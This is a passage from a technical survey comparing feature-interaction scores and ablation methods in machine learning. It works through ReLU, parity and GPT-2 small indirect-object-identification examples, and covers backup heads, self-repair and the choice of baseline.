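The sum runs over data rows $r$. $F_{ij}$ is the marginal value function with features $i$ and $j$ kept, shifted to have a mean of zero, and $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the same function with only one feature kept. The data are therefore the reference, and there is one score for the whole dataset.

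### One hidden unit

A network with a single hidden unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, is enough to separate these scores. With two features there is only one context, so the Shapley interaction index, order-2 Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the mixed difference. At the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 2, the scores are:

| Score | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed difference | 0 | 2 |
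| Integrated Hessians | 0 | 0.35 |
| Archipelago, distances set to 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Archipelago, actual distances | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the unit adds its inputs at all four corners of the rectangle, so the mixed difference is zero. With a baseline of $(-1,-1)$, the unit outputs zero at three of the corners, so the mixed difference equals its output at the fourth.

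Integrated Hessians gives a smaller value from $(-1,-1)$ because it looks only along the diagonal. Write $t = \alpha\beta$. Along the path, $x_1+x_2 = -2+4t$, so the line crosses the fold at $t = \tfrac12$. The second derivative is zero elsewhere and acts as a spike at the fold, with a total weight of $\tfrac14$ in terms of $t$, because the sum changes four times as fast as $t$ does. The product of two uniform random numbers has density $-\ln t$. Multiplying everything together gives

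$$\Gamma_{12} = 2\times2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times\ln 2 = \frac{\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.35.$$

The mixed difference instead adds up the second derivative over the whole rectangle, including the full length of the fold. If the baseline moves further out along the diagonal, the mixed difference stays at 2 while Integrated Hessians slowly rises towards 0.5.

Software conventions can cause further differences. Integrated Hessians gives the same score for the feature pair (1, 2) as for (2, 1), and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two, which makes the score $\ln 2$. Smoothing also changes the score slightly. With the softplus setting that Janizek and colleagues use in an illustration ($\beta = 10$), the score from the baseline $(0,0)$ is 0.04 instead of 0, because the smoothed function bends slightly there, where the original has its fold.

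Neural Interaction Detection gives 1 in both columns, as it would for any input. It also ignores the unit's bias, so $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+10)$ still scores 1, although it is additive wherever both features lie between −1 and 1.

Because the score depends on the weights, it can differ between networks that compute the same function, as Janizek and colleagues point out. In an appendix, Tsang and colleagues give the example

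$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) = x_1+x_2.$$

Each unit contributes 1, so this additive function scores 2, twice as much as the single unit that does produce an interaction. Another network that computes the same sum with separate units for each feature scores 0. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation may be more common, and the score would not reflect that either, because it uses absolute weights.

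### Contexts that pull in opposite directions

Detectors that share a baseline and a value function can still disagree about the interaction between two features, because it can depend on whether a third feature is present. For example, the parity of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For the input $(1,1,1)$ and a baseline of zero, if feature 3 is absent, restoring either feature 1 or feature 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but restoring both leaves it at 0, so the mixed difference is −2. If feature 3 is present, restoring either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring both leaves it at 1, so the mixed difference is +2.

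A uniform reference instead replaces each removed bit with a fair coin flip, so the average output is $\tfrac12$ unless all three bits are known. The mixed difference is therefore 0 without feature 3 and $\tfrac12$ with it. The table shows how each detector combines the mixed differences from these two contexts into a score for features 1 and 2.

| Score for features 1 and 2 | Uniform reference | Zero baseline |
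|---|---|---|
| Dividend (feature 3 absent) | 0 | −2 |
| Mixed difference with feature 3 present | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 1/6 | −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Archipelago, distances set to 1 | 1/8 | 4 |

In the last column, the pair has a strong negative interaction, a strong positive one or none. The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally, so −2 and 2 cancel. Shapley–Taylor gives two-thirds of the weight to the context without feature 3. Archipelago squares the values before averaging them, which prevents cancellation but discards the sign. Oh keeps all other features at their actual values when scoring a pair, which corresponds to the second row.

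The weight-based score again ignores the reference. With $s = x_1+x_2+x_3$, a network can compute parity as

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2),$$

and every pair in it then scores $1+2+2 = 5$. Integrated Hessians has a different difficulty, because its path from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ passes through fractional bits, for which parity has no defined value. It gives −0.064 for this network, but −0.056 for the polynomial $x_1+x_2+x_3-2(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)+4x_1x_2x_3$, which agrees with the network on all eight possible inputs.

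*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) also presents a theorem about parity. It reports that, with the uniform reference, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives $\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$, depending on the output. The zeros hold only if the analyst also reports third-order interactions, so that the three-way effect can be assigned to the triple. When pairs are the largest sets reported, Shapley–Taylor gives $\tfrac16$ and Faith-Shap gives $\tfrac14$, as in the table.

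Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single signed number per pair cannot describe how features cooperate, and propose three numbers per feature instead. They measure how much restoring a feature reduces the squared error in each context. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction. Redundancy is the reduction from restoring the feature alone minus the smallest reduction. Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from restoring the feature alone.

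For parity under the uniform reference, each feature gets a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of $\tfrac12$, which is a sensible description. With a zero baseline, the same definitions give −1, 2 and 0 at $(1,1,1)$, so pure synergy is measured as redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of background distribution defines what they measure. Their three scores carry more information than a single score, but they depend on the reference just as much.

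Oh gives a simpler case in which a signed score loses information. Take two bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The interaction is $-\tfrac14$ both for OR at $(1,1)$, where either feature alone is enough to make the output 1, and for AND at $(1,0)$, where feature 1 has no effect because feature 2 is 0. Oh labels the features "redundant" in the OR case and "gated" in the AND case, based on the effect of a feature alone, its effect in context, and the effect of the remaining features. In Oh's tests, the two cases could never be distinguished from interaction values alone, while the labels had an accuracy of about 0.75. Applying the same labelling rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well overall, so the extra information matters more than the choice of estimator.

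### Where larger interactions go

A detector that reports only single features and pairs must either omit a three-way interaction or spread it over smaller sets. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterise each method by how it distributes synergy functions, the pieces a function splits into once the baseline is fixed. Under a continuity condition, a derivative-based method is determined by how it distributes products of powers of the features.

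The simplest test is $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which is 1.

| Method | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orderings added | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

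The Shapley interaction index is not designed to make its scores add up to the change in output, so a pair's score should not be read as a share of that change. Integrated Hessians scores do add up to it, but the method gives part of every product to the features individually. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, it gives each feature a main effect of $\tfrac14$ and the pair only $\tfrac12$, although neither feature changes the output on its own.

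These rules can produce very different summaries of the same function. For three-feature parity with a zero baseline, order-2 Shapley–Taylor gives each feature a main effect of 1 and each pair an interaction of $-\tfrac23$. Faith-Shap gives each feature $\tfrac13$ and each pair 0, so parity looks additive. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, but the Faith-Shap approximation is wrong by $\tfrac23$ on every partly masked input. A large approximation error therefore suggests that the reported order is too low.

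Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that no single method satisfies all the axioms in the literature and the choice depends on the user's goal. Someone who wants a compact approximation of $v$ has a reason to use Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap is unsuitable for testing whether a particular pair interacts, because larger interactions can offset the pair's own dividend and produce a score of zero.

### An interaction or the total effect of a group

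Some disagreements come from comparing scores that measure different things. Archipelago's detector comes with a second score, ArchAttribute, which is the change in output when a group of features is restored to an otherwise masked input:

$$\phi(I) = v(I) - v(\emptyset).$$

The ArchAttribute score includes the group's main effects as well as its interactions. Suppose that restoring "bad" lowers a sentiment score by 2, restoring "awful" also lowers it by 2, and restoring both lowers it by 3. The mixed difference is $-3+2+2 = 1$, while ArchAttribute gives −3. The mixed difference is positive because of saturation, since the second negative word lowers the score by less than the first. Janizek and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT, a small language model, where the negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" all interacted positively with one another.

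Tsang and colleagues regard a positive score for "bad" and "awful" as a failure, because both words are negative. They compared several scores with people's ratings of the sentiment of phrases, using only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. The correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. But the ratings were of each phrase as a whole, which is close to what ArchAttribute measures. The result therefore supports using ArchAttribute to summarise a phrase, but it is not evidence that the other two methods measure interactions badly.

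Tsang and colleagues also compared detectors on a function with 40 features and two AND terms, each of which switches on only when all 20 of its features have their actual values. Archipelago's detector separated true pairs from false ones perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor did no better than chance. Tsang and colleagues attribute the difference to the contexts that the methods consider. Yet the exact Shapley interaction index is at least $\tfrac{2}{19}$ for every true pair and 0 for every other pair, so it would also rank them perfectly. Each pair has $2^{38}$ contexts, and for most true pairs the mixed difference is zero unless the context contains 18 particular features. The poor results are therefore probably due to the difficulty of estimating the index rather than to its definition.

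### Dividing by the joint effect

Normalisation explains one of the largest gaps between detectors in recent tests. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, split the variance of a pair's joint effect into a part $M$ from the main effects and a part $\Delta$ from the interaction, so that

$$H^2 = \frac{\Delta}{M+\Delta}.$$

Some detectors rank pairs by $\Delta$ alone, as Inglis and colleagues did. Adding a function of one feature to the model leaves $\Delta$ unchanged but can change $H^2$ greatly. For inputs spread uniformly over the square from −1 to 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ has an $H^2$ of 0.2. Adding the linear term $3x_1$ lowers it to about 0.01, although every mixed difference stays the same.

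Gao and Sun give the exact condition for a reversal. If pair $u$ has a larger $\Delta$ than pair $v$, then $H^2$ nevertheless ranks $v$ higher whenever $M_u/\Delta_u > M_v/\Delta_v$. In their example, all features are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the fitted model is

$$10x_1 + x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_3x_4,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny fitting error. The true pair has an $H^2$ of $\tfrac{1}{101}$. The spurious pair has an $H^2$ of 1, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, because it has no main effects to dilute its interaction.

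Parity shows the same instability. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, averaging over the third bit leaves a constant, so $H^2$ for any pair is zero divided by zero. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.49 instead, $H^2$ is 0.999, although $\Delta$ is only 0.0001 and the total output variance is 0.25.

Gao and Sun tested the effect on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 data rows and 32 repetitions for each function. Recall@15 is the share of true pairs that a detector ranks among its top 15.

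| Model | Score | Recall@15 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $\Delta$ | 0.88 |
| Boosted trees | TreeSHAP | 0.87 |
| Boosted trees | $H^2$ | 0.48 |
| Softplus network | $\Delta$ | 0.95 |
| Softplus network | Integrated Hessians | 0.94 |
| Softplus network | Neural Interaction Detection | 0.67 |

For each type of model, the scores came from the same fitted models, and $H^2$ and $\Delta$ used the same grid of feature values, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.88 is due to the division in $H^2$. Among the false pairs in the top 15 of $H^2$, 88% joined two irrelevant features. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest values of $\Delta$, but only five of them reached the top 15 of $H^2$. The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features whose interactions, measured by $\Delta$, were at least ten thousand times weaker.

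$H^2$ is still a reasonable measure of how much of a pair's joint effect two separate one-feature plots would miss. But it is misleading as a way to find the strongest interactions, especially since extrapolation between correlated features can also inflate it.

The near tie between $\Delta$ and Integrated Hessians shows that detectors with different references can agree well on which pairs interact, even if they disagree about strength at a given input. The lower result for Neural Interaction Detection needs careful interpretation because the method's performance depends on how the network is trained. Tsang and colleagues designed it for networks trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. In their tests on ten functions, its average AUC (the probability that a true pair outranks a false one) was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for a statistic based on partial dependence from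 the Friedman and Popescu paper that introduced $H^2$.

The network's architecture also affected the scores. Tsang and colleagues added small side networks, one per feature, to handle main effects. This improved the AUC on one function from 0.85 to 0.996 but lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70. On the second function, the side networks had learned separate parabolas in place of a true three-way interaction. A detector can therefore score low on such a test because the network never learned the interaction.

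### Scores for one input and scores for a region

A global detector can report an interaction that a local one correctly scores as zero. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, the mixed difference between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is 0, while $H^2$ over the square $[-1,1]^2$ is 0.2. They differ because the function is linear across the points used in the local difference, while the square includes both sides of the fold at $x_1+x_2=0$. When the local score uses the same square as its reference, it is $\tfrac13$ at $(1,1)$ and $-\tfrac23$ at $(1,-1)$, so no single local value represents the whole region.

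Global scores also differ in how they depend on the region. In an appendix, Tsang and colleagues approximate the hidden unit by a quadratic function and measure the interaction by the coefficient of $x_1x_2$. The table compares this coefficient with $H^2$ and with $\sqrt{\Delta}$, the typical size of the interaction, for uniformly distributed inputs.

| Range of each feature | $H^2$ | $\sqrt{\Delta}$ | Coefficient of $x_1x_2$ |
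|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the range leaves $H^2$ unchanged, doubles the second score and halves the coefficient. $H^2$ is a ratio, so the larger scale cancels out. The coefficient falls because it measures the interaction per unit of change in each feature, and the same fold now makes up a smaller part of the region.

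The quadratic approximation is also one of the justifications for using the minimum in Neural Interaction Detection. For a unit with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ and inputs between −1 and 1, the size of the interaction coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of $|a_1|$ and $|a_2|$, provided the region is centred on the fold. On the square from 0 to 1, our unit's coefficient is zero, but its weight score is still 1. The score has no explicit reference, but interpreting it as the strength of an interaction assumes a particular range of inputs.

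Test sets for detectors are also affected. Gao and Sun examined 104 pairs that a standard benchmark labels as interacting because the features appear in the same term of a formula. For 40 of them, the interaction was below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Two had no interaction because the terms are additive over the range of the inputs, but the benchmark would still score a detector as correct for reporting them.

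Reporting separate results for regions where the model is nearly additive can reduce such disagreements. Herbinger and colleagues' method for finding interacting features already divides the data this way. For the hidden unit, splitting each feature at zero creates four smaller squares. The function is additive in two of them, and in the other two the typical interaction is half its original size. Averaged over all four squares, the squared interaction is one-eighth of its original value. Local and global scores calculated inside an additive square agree exactly if the replacements also come from that square.

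The network still contains the interaction after the splits, but the description of the regions now captures it, since the effect of feature 1 depends on which square the input is in. Approximating a diagonal fold closely takes many rectangular regions, so this approach works best when a few thresholds account for most of the interaction.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, detectors may disagree about which pair of features interacts, and the result also depends on the type of model. Gao and Sun generated data with an interaction between two features and added a noisy copy of each, with a correlation of 0.9. They then applied LENS, a selection method that trains two models on separate data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the first one's interaction pattern strongly enough. LENS returned the true pair together with two proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs with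 boosted trees and 50 features, but it returned the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs with neural networks.

The trees had really learned the proxy interactions, at about a seventh of the strength of the true one. When Gao and Sun raised the threshold for interaction strength far enough to remove most of the proxies, they also lost 84% of the benchmark interactions that they considered strong enough to matter.

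In a second design, the target was additive, but some inputs were again correlated at 0.9. LENS returned a false interacting pair in 9 of 60 runs with neural networks, and in none when the features were independent. Replication across networks does not rule out such false pairs, because two networks trained the same way can make the same extrapolation error.

Oh offers a sampler that draws replacement rows from the explained input's neighbours, which it finds using the two features most correlated with the one under study. Like conditional replacement, this makes the masked inputs more realistic. But Oh uses the same row in all four evaluations of the mixed difference, so an additive model still gets an interaction of exactly zero, which a conditional value function does not guarantee.

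A drawback of drawing reference rows only from nearby data is that the narrower reference tends to shrink the measured interaction. Two analysts who both use Oh's formula can therefore disagree because one draws rows from the whole dataset and the other from nearby rows.

Interaction rankings can change after retraining even when the detector and reference stay the same. In French motor insurance data, Gao and Sun found that vehicle age and region formed the fourth strongest pair on average. Yet a second set of boosted trees, trained on different policies, never reproduced more than 21% of the pair's pattern. In one split, both models learned regional corrections of similar size for new cars, but the corrections mostly did not match. Such disagreement comes from the data each model was trained on, so changing the detector would not resolve it.

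## Interactions between internal components under zero, mean and resampling ablation

The value function can also be defined over a network's internal components. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later components take as input. Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value. If $S$ is the set of components left intact, $v(S)$ is the network's output when the other components under study are ablated. Mixed differences are then computed from $v$ as before.

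An attention head that is left intact still computes the same function, but its output can change when an upstream component is ablated. An input feature that is kept retains its value whatever else is removed. Some experiments instead insert the output that the head had on the original prompt, which gives a different value function.

### What replaces a component

Many of these experiments use GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, and the indirect object identification task. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

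Li and Janson (2024) compared several types of ablation on this task in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablating one component at a time. They measured damage by how far the ablated model's predictions moved from the original ones. The last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of each method's damage, for the median component.

| Ablation | Replacement output | Counterpart for input features | Optimal damage as a share |
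|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | zero baseline | 11% |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | mean baseline | 33% |
| Resampling | output on another random prompt | marginal reference distribution | 18% |
| Counterfactual | output on a matched prompt without the key information | separate baseline for each input | 89% |
| Optimal | constant that does the least damage | baseline fitted to the model | 100% |

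Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of misleading information in the replacement value, which can make later components respond as if the prompt were different or put them in states that never occurred in training.

Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation all delete everything the component knew about the prompt. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore be spoofing. By this reasoning, spoofing causes about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation for the median component, and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. (Counterfactual ablation is harder to compare, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so preserves some information.)

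Zero ablation is severe partly because it removes a head's average output as well as its variation between prompts, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Later components may depend on that average even if it carries no information about the prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

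Spoofing can also create interactions. Suppose two heads do unrelated jobs, but zeroing either one disrupts later layers and lowers the logit difference by 1. If zeroing both lowers it by only 1.2, the mixed difference is $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$, so the heads appear to cooperate. If the later layers are robust to one disruption but not two, the mixed difference is negative, and the heads appear to back each other up.

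### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss by roughly tripling their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

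With a perfect backup, the two heads act like the OR function with a zero baseline. The output is 1 if either head is intact, so the mixed difference is again −1, which indicates redundancy. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, just as ablating an irrelevant head would change nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one.

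Papers that measure damage often reverse the sign, because the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages is the mixed difference multiplied by −1. Some also swap the labels "redundancy" and "synergy". *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) found that ablating attention heads and selected MLP components together in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, had 24% less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, and calls this redundancy. But the joint damage is also less than the sum for two links in a chain, since breaking both does no more harm than breaking one. The mixed difference is positive in that case, which Aghilar and colleagues call synergy.

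The size of a backup interaction depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. Suppose a later component outputs the larger of two heads' outputs, and both heads always output the same value, 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. On a prompt where both output 1, the later component still outputs 1 if only one head is ablated, so the interaction is $v(\emptyset) - 1$, where $v(\emptyset)$ is the output with both heads ablated. The last column shows the result when the heads' shared value is 6 or 5 instead of 1 or 0, respectively.

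| Replacement for both heads | Signal 0 or 1 | Signal 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −6 |
| Mean | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampling, both from the same prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampling, each from its own prompt | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The heads are redundant in every row, but the measured strength varies by a factor of four in one column and 24 in the other. Most of the −6 comes from the constant 5 that both heads output on every prompt.

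Optimal ablation also requires choosing which constants to use when both heads are ablated. Single ablations do not determine them, because replacing one head with any constant of 0 or less does no damage while the other is intact. Refitting the constants for the pair, with squared error as the loss, gives −0.5, but each coalition then has its own baseline. If the loss is absolute error instead, refitting could give even an additive network an interaction, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

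### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it between whole layers, using replacement activations from other prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B under resampling ablation, although the repair was incomplete.

Different mechanisms can produce the same negative interaction. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when the name movers are ablated, backup heads attend more to the names they copy, while negative heads, which normally lower those names' logits, attend to them less.

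Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a backup component was already responding to the ablated component before the ablation, which only changes what the backup responds to rather than switching it on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried about half of the answer.

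Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ the partner's activation minus the original one. Replacing the activation with $a$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-a)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a downstream component $r$ is roughly a straight line between −1 and 1:

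$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The interaction between the core neuron and $r$ is the change in $r$'s contribution when the core neuron is ablated:

$$E_r(1) - E_r(\lambda) = \gamma_r(1-\lambda).$$

For a component that opposes the core neuron, $\gamma_r$ is negative, and so is the interaction. Swapping in the partner's activation gives twice the interaction that the midpoint gives. (This is not quite a mixed difference with fixed replacements, because the experiment recalculates the replacement for $r$ at each dose.)

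The dose from zero ablation depends on the prompt. If the core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −0.5 for the true statement and 0.5 for the false one, so the interactions are $1.5\gamma_r$ and $0.5\gamma_r$ respectively.

If the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value for individual pairs. Resampling from such data changes little when the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer, but is close to a full swap when it comes from a statement with the opposite answer.

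Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Those two doses lay between the fitted ones, so the test supports a smooth response more than an exactly straight line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

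Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, similarly found that the interaction between a single head and the rest of GPT-2 small grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's original activation and its replacement. They also bounded the size of the interaction by the product of the change in the head's activation, the change in the rest of the network's activations, and the curvature of the later computation.

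The choice of counterfactual prompt affects the measured interactions. With prompts that contained three unrelated names, inserting the original output of name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) into an otherwise counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Replacing that output with its counterfactual value in an otherwise original run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. The difference between these two effects, −2.28, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Across the whole model, the rank correlation between these two ways of scoring heads was 0.51, but it rose to 0.92 when the counterfactual prompts only swapped the two names.

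### Ten heads, then 26

Aghilar and colleagues, whose parity theorem showed how a single score can hide a three-way interaction, also measured interactions between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. They selected ten heads with known roles and tested all 1,024 coalitions under mean ablation. They computed the replacement means from 30 sentences, with the names changed so that none repeated. Each coalition's value was its logit difference averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five sets of prompts.

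Each pair has $2^8 = 256$ contexts, one for every subset of the other eight heads. Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its largest positive mixed difference in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one. Synergy exceeded redundancy in 35 of the 45 pairs (78%), and in 204 of 325 pairs (63%) when they extended the analysis to 26 heads.

The table shows the averages for some roles. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repetition.

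| Heads paired | Pairs (10 heads) | Synergy | Redundancy | Pairs (26 heads) | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition with each other | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 6 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Name movers with each other | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | 6 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Induction with name movers | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 16 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
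| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Most rows mix old pairs with new ones, so their averages can change even if no pair did. Only the first row contains the same six pairs in both runs, and their balance went from clear synergy to slightly more redundancy than synergy. The other 16 heads had the same status in every coalition in the first run but could be intact or ablated in the second, which placed the six pairs in new contexts.

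But new contexts cannot explain the whole change. A second run that covered every context would have included the original 256, so a pair's largest positive mixed difference could not have fallen. The drop in synergy from 0.200 to 0.148 must have another cause, perhaps different prompts or incomplete sampling of the 67 million possible coalitions.

The effects of single heads are better evidence that the choice of heads matters. Measuring a head's effect when it is the only selected head left intact takes just two coalitions, so no contexts need to be sampled. For S-inhibition head 8.6, this effect fell from 0.467 with ten selected heads to 0.017 with 26, and for name mover 9.9 it fell from −0.052 to −0.525.

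That last figure is negative, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the same head alone raised the logit difference by 2.58. The two negative name movers also have opposite effects in the two experiments, lowering the logit difference in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment and raising it by more than 1 in the 26-head run. These differences probably arise because Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted each head's original output, while Aghilar and colleagues let the head compute a new one. With the S-inhibition heads ablated, a name mover may copy the wrong name, and a negative name mover may then raise the logit difference by suppressing that name.

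The measured effect of ablating a circuit also depends on the state of the heads outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from counterfactual prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when it was not. The reference therefore includes which components are allowed to vary and the state of all the others, as well as the replacement values.

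### Comparisons between ablation types

Aghilar and colleagues did not compare ablation types on this task, and they tested different background distributions only on tabular data. Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure the same pairs of components under more than one type of ablation. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identifies three interchangeable backup heads by ablating heads in pairs, but the reported scores use zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves resampling and optimal ablation to future work.

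*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) compares deleting a component with replacing its activation with one from another prompt. In an idealised model, deletion changes the output in proportion to the original activation, while replacement changes it in proportion to the difference between the two activations, so neither effect limits the size of the other. Khemais examined both interventions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, but reports interactions only for deletion, where they were measurably nonzero in three of five cases.

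The best evidence so far comes from comparing separate studies of GPT-2 small. Aghilar and colleagues used mean ablation and found that mixed differences between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name were positive on average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from individual counterfactual prompts and found positive mixed differences for all 36 pairs of these heads. Both results fit a chain in which the S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repeated name.

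Both studies also found negative interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers. Negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact, but only by 0.62 when that head is ablated. The mixed difference is −0.63 because head 8.6 makes head 10.7 more harmful, not because one head backs up the other.

For these groups of heads, the signs therefore stayed the same when the ablation type changed. The change was mild, though, because both studies took their replacements from prompts in which no name repeats. Zero ablation could give different results.

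## Is there a correct baseline?

For the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,2)$, four baselines gave interactions of 4, 1, 0 and −1. If one of those baselines were correct, the other three results would be mistakes. Some researchers argue that the correct baseline is the one that produces the fewest interactions. Others choose an input at which a decision could go either way, or one that matches the comparison the user has in mind. Another view is that no baseline is correct until someone has said what they want to know.

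### The fewest interactions

Ren and colleagues argue that removing a feature should switch off every interaction that includes it without creating new ones, and that a wrong baseline splits one interaction into many. They also observe that trained networks tend to be sparse, with fewer than 100 dividends usually enough to approximate the output on every masked version of an input. They conclude by Occam's razor that the baseline with the fewest dividends best represents how the network works.

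Taken literally, this means choosing $b$ to minimise the number of dividends above some threshold $\tau$, added up over many inputs:

$$\min_b \sum_x \#\{S : |m(S)| > \tau\}.$$

An image has too many subsets of features to count them all, so Ren and colleagues penalise only the effects among few features, where the fragments of a split interaction appear. They keep a small set $S$ of features (at most a fifth of them for images), restore one more feature $i$, and record the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change is the sum of the dividends of all sets that combine $i$ with a subset of $S$. They then use gradient descent to adjust the baseline, but not the network, to make these changes small.

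To compare masking methods, they divided images into an 8 × 8 grid and masked random cells. They added up the absolute dividends in the masked image, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed most of the original effects and created few new ones. The table shows the average ratio over 20 images from each dataset.

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
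|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both datasets. Mean replacement ranks second on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10.

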